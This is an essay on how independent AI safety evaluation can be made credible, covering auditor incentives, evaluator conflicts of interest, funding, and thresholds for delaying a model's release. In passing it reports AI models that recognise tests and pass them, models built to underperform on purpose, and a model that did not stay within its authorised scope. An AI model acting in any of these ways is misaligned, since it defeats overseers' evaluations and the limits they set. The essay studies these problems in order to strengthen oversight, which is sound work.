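The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a field experiment on this problem in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The economists left about half of 473 factories under this system and changed the rules for the rest:

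1. The economists assigned the auditors at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

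The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not the auditors' character. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. That would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd, although most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

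The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which rule mattered most. It also took place where a technician could remeasure the same chimney and the regulator could close a factory. An outsider can repeat an AI test in much the same way, but there is no instrument for checking an evaluator's judgement that a risk is "low".

### METR's account of its own limits

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict of interest by not charging AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. It relies on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR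 approved the final text.

METR has been candid about how it depends on companies in other ways. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR explains that its work relies on good relationships with them, and that this affected the exercise. It was one reason for letting companies withdraw silently. METR also describes several smaller decisions:

- It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement.
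- It set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Any careful editor would cut a weak claim that didn't matter much. The worry is that METR might have kept an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR chose to disclose them.

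A company's ability to leave silently seems more serious. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left after seeing METR's private report. The public report would have described only the other four, making the industry look safer than it was. Nobody outside the exercise can tell whether something like this happened.

A commenter on METR's post wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Funding the evaluator through donations can't fix that imbalance. METR's later agreement with Anthropic gives the company no veto, which solves much of the publication problem, but METR still works there by invitation.

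### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Six days after Dario Amodei promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic, more than 100 people signed a letter on what would make such arrangements credible. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Stephen Casper. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

1. *Independence.* Frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. No payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.
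2. *Different viewpoints.* Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. *Transparency.* Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be time-limited and only protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
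4. *Protection from retaliation.* Evaluators should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident of their funding even if they embarrass the company.
5. *Access.* Evaluators should see what senior staff who do similar risk assessments see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

The conditions cover most kinds of dependence but barely address shared careers. They also don't forbid a company from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat auditors show why this may not be enough, since a factory could pay the same fee for any reading and still hire someone else the next year. This is presumably why the Forum also asks for secure funding.

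Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, and would gain if companies could not hire consultancies that also sell them other services. This is a reason to check their argument, but the history of auditing supports it. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

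OpenAI published seven principles of its own four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but it mainly protects the company when the finding is about how managers made a decision.

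### Evaluators with business ties

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead it. Since December 2025, the two companies have also run a joint business group that helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. If Accenture reported that Claude was dangerous, it would be criticising a product that its own consultants recommend.

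This seems to break the Forum's condition on other commercial business. However, Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's fee more easily than a small non-profit could, and it has a reputation to protect. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with a reputation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

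OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire, one of its four assessors. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, which might one day make Goodfire's owners a better offer.

In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of a team that assesses it, according to Mother Jones. A company needs to run security checks on people who will see its secrets. But if it can reject somebody without giving a reason, it can keep out the person most likely to find fault.

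### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as companies, because employees tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR had been part of his job during the Hugging Face investigation. He believes the real reason was that he kept warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies says he took care to remove sensitive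 details before sharing material, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. It has not said publicly what the breach was.

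The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not explaining itself. The researchers may not have known or described everything OpenAI found. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but those outsiders hadn't seen the investigation. An independent lawyer could read OpenAI's file and say whether it supported the charge, without publishing any secrets.

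The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was justified. Its remaining staff know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did wrong. Some will probably tell evaluators less. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Mowshowitz considers the quality of those rules an early test of the company's intentions.

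The case also shows how small the field is. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring AI models' written reasoning. Korbak was then at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties may make reviewers reluctant to criticise old colleagues or risk a future job, but they also help reviewers know how a company works and whom to ask. OpenAI has rules for its assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before somebody moves between a company and its reviewer.

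### The UN panel's donors

A panel of scientists can write a report without a company's permission, but it still needs money. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members of the UN's AI panel, a reporter asked how an organisation that was running out of cash would support the panel. He replied that there would be many possibilities for finding funds, according to the UN transcript.

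The panel later named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. Tucker and colleagues objected in July that it had not published the amounts, any conditions attached, or declarations of members' interests. They added that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

On 25 September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed alleged in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. People can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, so this acknowledgement is not an admission of bias.

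At least one tie of this general kind is public. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt's. Tallinn had led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Schmidt had invested in the same round. The connection is indirect, and both men have funded many AI projects. It also isn't clear which way it would bias Bengio, who is one of the most outspoken people about AI's dangers.

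Some members have more direct ties. Joelle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) notes. Guterres had said all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution, but someone whose employer builds frontier models can't easily ignore that employer's interests. Governments can create conflicts too. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee partly over an alleged role in running a large state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

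Ahmed's allegation therefore has some support as a claim about ties, but no good public evidence shows that a donor changed any of the panel's findings. The panel's first brief was very critical of OpenAI, which an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted, though an investor in a rival might not have minded. The panel could answer most doubts by publishing its members' interests and the terms of its funding.

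### Keeping people who have ties

The simplest response would be to exclude everyone with a tie to a developer. The UN panel would then lose Barral, and METR might lose its founder. Reviewers would be more independent, but they would know less about how companies train their models and would be easier to mislead. Strict exclusion would also leave the work to people who have never wanted a job in AI or a grant from the field's donors, and they may have biases of their own. There are three milder options.

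Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy and lets readers make up their own minds, but it can backfire. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is most useful to someone who can check the advice or reject the adviser.

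**Recusal** means a member stands aside from particular decisions. Barral could sit out a finding about Google but still contribute to one about child safety. Recusal works for a brief on a single company's accident, but less well for general questions, such as whether models can recognise tests, because the answer affects every developer.

**Mixed panels** include people with competing ties. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug advisory committees from 1997 to 2011. On average, members had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose product was under review, but those with financial ties only to that company had a 63% chance. She found no such bias among members who also had ties to its competitors. The members didn't receive their ties at random, so some may have worked for a company because they already liked its products.

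If AI is similar, a reviewer who has advised Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may be less biased than one who has advised only the company under review. But ties to competing companies don't cancel out an interest that all the companies share, such as avoiding an expensive law. A mixed panel would also need members from outside the industry, and it could apply IARC's rule on specialists to people with strong industry ties.

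### Central funding, random assignment and legal powers

These rules apply to individual reviewers. The Gujarat experiment suggests changing the system they work in:

| Arrangement | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding | A company couldn't reward or punish an evaluator through its fees | The company could refuse access, and whoever ran the fund would gain influence over evaluators |
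| Random assignment | A company couldn't look for a lenient evaluator | There may be too few qualified evaluators to choose from |
| Statutory powers | A company would have to admit reviewers and hand over records | The agency might lack staff, lose its political support or keep its findings secret |

Central funding has good precedents. The body that oversees American accounting firms gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers, so no company can cut off its funding. AI developers could pay a similar fee into a fund that another organisation managed. This would also help non-profits such as METR, whose donors may lose interest or own shares in a developer.

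Random assignment would be harder. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, because banks that chose their own agency could shop around for a good rating. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final law, and the assignment system was never set up. Assignment would be more difficult in AI because evaluators aren't interchangeable. SecureBio can't do Apollo's work on deception, so a lottery would have to run separately for each subject, perhaps between two or three candidates.

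Random checks would also be a weaker deterrent when each evaluator does few evaluations. If an outside body repeated a random fifth of all evaluations, an evaluator that did ten a year would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once, while one that did two a year would have a 36% chance. The outside body would therefore need to repeat a much larger share of AI evaluations to get the same deterrent effect.

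Only legal powers can compel a company to give access. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which none of OpenAI's assessors can do. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for regular review, because it usually starts after something has gone wrong and the lawyers are trying to win a case rather than estimate a risk.

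The three arrangements would work best together. A law could require developers to admit an evaluator chosen by lottery from an accredited list, with a compulsory fee to pay for the work. Without the law, a developer could turn away any evaluator it disliked, and without the lottery and the fee, it could comply by admitting a friendly one.

### How to tell whether an arrangement works

A government could test these ideas before making them permanent. It could randomly split a few dozen safety claims from several developers into two groups. In one group, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. In the other, an outside body would choose the evaluator and a central fund would pay. A separate team would then check the verdicts without knowing which group they came from. If the evaluators chosen by developers wrongly accepted more claims, the government could use the difference to estimate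 roughly how many extra errors the old arrangement causes.

Evaluators may also fail to report a problem because they lack the skill to find it, rather than because they are timid, and a test with planted faults would help to distinguish the two. With the company's agreement, a third party could alter some monitoring records or supply a model trained to have a hidden unwanted behaviour. The organisers would then compare the evaluators' private notes with their published reports. An evaluator that never noticed the fault needs better methods or more access, while one that noticed it and left it out has a problem with independence.

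A cheaper check would be to deposit every draft of an evaluation in an outside archive, including the version the company saw before publication. Researchers could then count how often findings became milder or harsher after the company commented, since corrections of honest mistakes should produce both kinds of change.

It would also help to record what happens to evaluators after they publish unfavourable findings. In November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. If Anthropic renews METR's access on the same terms, that will be modest evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. If companies generally renew access after favourable reports but not after unfavourable ones, readers should give the favourable reports much less weight.

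## How much evidence should be enough to act

An evaluator of a company's new model might have full access, secure funding and no ties to the company, and still report only that the model has about a 2% chance of doing serious harm. Someone then has to decide whether 2% is low enough. Better science can improve the estimate, but how much risk to accept depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

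### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to weigh this risk as part of their work. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

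One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. His reply isn't entirely convincing, because the scientist could report a range and admit to being unsure of it.

Heather Douglas's better answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that scientists make judgement calls long before they have a probability to report, and officials never see most of them. Her main example is a 1978 study that regulators relied on to set limits for dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rats' livers on three occasions and counted a different number of tumours each time. On the last occasion, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

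A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead regulators to set the limit too loosely, while calling them all malignant may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, but the pathologists could recognize the rats given higher doses by their other liver damage.

People who score AI tests face similar choices, as OpenAI did when it decided how to count GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which error the scorer was trying to avoid. Experts can report the score each rule would produce, but someone accountable to the public should decide which error is worse.

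### What courts require

Courts set different standards of proof for different kinds of mistake. In an ordinary civil case, the claim only has to be more likely true than not, because wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad. Criminal courts demand much more. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means convicting only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for decisions such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital.

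Deciding whether to hold back an AI model is more like deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, where a judge may stop an activity before either side has proved its case. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner put the rule as a formula. The court should stop the activity if:

P × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting)

P is the probability that the person asking for the injunction would win at trial. If refusing the injunction could do far more harm than granting it, a fairly small P is enough, though courts won't act on a negligible one.

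Expert witnesses may help a court estimate P, but judges and legislators set the standard. In AI, a company's own staff often estimate the risk, and the company also decides how much risk is acceptable.

### A worked release decision

Suppose delaying a model would cause a loss of 1 unit, and releasing it might cause harm equal to a loss of 200 units. If a delay would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1/200, or 0.5%. Reviewers who start by thinking that 2% of models like this one are dangerous would therefore delay it if they had no more evidence.

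They then run a test that clears 90% of safe models. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 9,800 safe. What a pass means depends on how many of the dangerous ones the test catches:

| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Decision after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 8,820 | 0.45% | Release |
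| 60% | 80 | 8,820 | 0.90% | Delay |

The model, the costs and the result are the same in both rows, so the decision depends on the quality of the test. In this example, a pass can justify release only if the test catches at least about 78% of dangerous models. The 60% test doesn't help with this decision, because reviewers would delay the model whether it passed or failed. Hardly any system cards give a catch rate, though readers need one to know how much evidence a pass provides.

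Two weak tests can provide as much evidence as one good test if their errors are independent. In that case, a model that passed two of the 60% tests would have about a 0.40% chance of being dangerous. But if a dangerous model passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably pass the second too, so the second pass would add little evidence.

The example also assumes that delay would prevent the harm. If delay prevented only a tenth of the expected harm, perhaps because a rival was about to release a similar model, the threshold for delaying would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

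### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

A small disagreement about the 2% starting estimate, which nobody can measure, would also reverse the decision. If reviewers started at 3%, a pass on the better test would lower the estimate only to about 0.7%, and they would delay the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe two sound ways to estimate a risk. Insurers use past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. Where there are few past cases, a good theory can help. For example, astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones will happen. Extinction from AI has neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so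 forecasters have only personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026), he also said that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

*AI Survival Stories* (2026) tries to be more systematic by sorting the ways humanity might survive AI and using them to roughly estimate the risk. A critic can then dispute one step instead of the whole estimate, but people still have to judge how likely each step is.

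Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can make the estimates trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, telling them apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts. In the worked example, where the bar is 0.5%, the cautious forecaster would recommend delaying every model, however safe.

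The figure of a hundred million is so large because Narayanan and Kapoor mix rare events with ordinary ones. An organiser who asked only about rare events could detect the difference much faster. Out of 1,000 events that each had a 0.1% chance, about one should happen, while the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten. But the organiser would still have to find rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and we lack similar cases.

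They also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the numbers behind them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the essay's view of AI turned out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments can adopt these without agreeing on how likely AI risks are.

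In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a government intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of a harm that hasn't happened yet or bypasses the normal democratic process. The same applies if it restricts people who wouldn't directly cause the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse. On this basis they had little objection to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

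After the attack on Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Two months later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by the same writers and Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL. It will gather evidence on questions such as whether AI might soon improve itself. The writers accept that AI could transform society, but still think that preparing society to withstand harm is the most neglected defence.

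Many of these measures are worth taking whatever the risk turns out to be, but they don't settle whether to release a particular model next week.

### Why refusing to estimate also sets a bar

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to allow a release or stop it. In the worked example, it acts as if the probability of harm were below 0.5% if it allows the release, and higher if it stops it. Leaving out the number hides this assumption, so nobody can challenge it.

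A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development would make things worse. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also objects to setting some dangers aside as "speculative".

These replies show that any decision requires assumptions about risk, but they don't make anyone's estimate more reliable. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to show how little evidence the estimates rest on. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces that nobody has seen. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a *belief* of 1/6 that a star will come up. Up to four faces could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, and the gap between the two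 figures represents ignorance about the hidden faces.

Lohn shows that two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% might mean quite different things:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorant | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

With a bar of 0.5%, Expert A's answer clearly favours delay. Expert B's belief is below the bar but their plausibility is far above it, so comparing these numbers with the bar doesn't settle whether to delay. Officials would have to choose whether to treat ignorance as a reason to wait. Lohn suggests that they ask experts separately about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, so that they at least know when they face this choice.

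Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems strongest for extinction risk and weaker for many release decisions. Lohn points out that computer break-ins are common enough to collect statistics on. Those statistics give a starting point for estimating how much a new model would help hackers, even if the estimate is still rough.

### OpenAI's precautionary labels

Companies set their own thresholds for action, and these differ widely. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In the 2025 version, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

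In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model met the definition, even though it had no definitive evidence that it did. This was a sensible rule because a false alarm would mean only some unnecessary safeguards.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a more serious threshold on 7 August, when it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical". It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI's leaders classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and two days later they began releasing it, with its full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. The label changed the conditions of release but didn't prevent it, so whether the decision was right depends on whether the safeguards work, which needs separate evidence.

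One weakness of a "cannot rule out" rule is that developers can rule out less and less as models improve and start to get top scores on existing tests. Eventually the rule would put every new model in the top category, and the label would no longer help people tell which models are more dangerous.

### Anthropic's thresholds and its pause commitment

Anthropic used a precautionary rule in May 2025, when it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out the need for them. It has been less cautious in its own verdicts on CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged it to be below CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, the low feasibility scores seem to have outweighed the rise in estimated working time.

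Anthropic seems to have asked whether the evidence showed that its model had crossed the threshold, while OpenAI asked whether the evidence could rule that out. Given an ambiguous result, OpenAI could therefore treat a model as over the threshold while Anthropic treats a similar model as under it. Companies should state in advance whether an inconclusive result counts as crossing a threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic also changed how it would respond to a dangerous result. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Competition was the deciding factor rather than a finding about any model, and the company again made the decision itself.

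The worked example partly supports Anthropic, since the bar for delaying should be higher if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway. But every company can reason this way, and they might all release models that each would have held back if it could have relied on the others to do the same. A company needs an agreement with its rivals or a law that binds them all, because it can't solve this problem by improving its own estimates.

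### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without being ordered to by any outside body, and it had better evidence than most of these verdicts rest on. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, so OpenAI had seen the bad behaviour rather than inferring it from gaps in its knowledge.

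OpenAI also lost relatively little by waiting. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it said approached Astra's quality (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #188*). By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). The episode shows that OpenAI will withhold a model when its own tests go badly and it has something else to sell. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the result were ambiguous and a rival had just taken the lead.

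### If-then commitments

Companies can make *if-then commitments*, like the if-then protocols that the *Science* group recommended to governments. Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, set out the usual form in 2024: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if they aren't ready.

Suppose one minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a model will soon be able to guide a novice through making a virus, and another puts the chance at 2%. They are unlikely to agree on whether to restrict AI today, but they may both accept a rule that requires strict safeguards if a model gains that ability. If the safeguards would cost 1 unit, the worried minister expects the rule to cost 0.5 units and the sceptic expects it to cost 0.02, so the sceptic gives up very little by agreeing.

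The method doesn't settle disagreements about what to do once the capability appears. Someone who thinks the possibility of criminal misuse never justifies government restrictions on a tool would reject the rule at any probability. The method also needs a test that can detect the capability. If the test misses 40% of dangerous models, the commitment will not take effect in 40% of the cases it was written for.

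Commitments also fail when their thresholds are vague, and Stelling and colleagues found that many are. Zvi Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic should have set that number before the exercise began, for example by saying that the model would count as having crossed CB-2 if any team scored 6 out of 10.

Companies can also revise a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between one risk report and the next, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some revisions are justified, since people who wrote a threshold two years ago may have misunderstood the danger. But sceptics may agree to a threshold because it would bind a company only in an emergency, and worried people because it would bind the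 company then. Neither group gets what it agreed to if the company can rewrite the threshold before its models reach it.

A company could revise its thresholds as it learns without abandoning its commitment. It could announce each revision before testing the next model, get an outside body to approve the revision, and report that model's results against both the old and new thresholds. Readers would then see whether the model had passed only because the threshold had changed.

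### Measuring the tests and publishing the costs

Researchers could do a lot to settle the factual part of this dispute by measuring how many dangerous models a test catches. They could repeat the UK AI Security Institute's exercise with models built to underperform. If testers caught all of the first 13, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the test catches more than 78% of models like these, about what the worked example requires. The result would probably be an upper limit, because people would have built the deception into the models.

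Forecasters could test Narayanan and Kapoor's objection by making public predictions about several hundred unlikely AI events over the next few years, such as a cyberattack of a stated size. If about 1% of the events they called 1% likely happened, and a far smaller share of those they called 0.1% likely, governments would have some reason to use their estimates for similar harms. That result wouldn't show that forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction.

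No experiment can show how many months of delay we should accept to avoid a given disaster. A legislature could decide this openly, as British regulators have done for industrial hazards. They generally treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 to a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. People can argue about those figures and change them. With an equivalent standard for AI, developers would know before training a model how good their evidence had to be, and everyone else could check whether they had met the standard.
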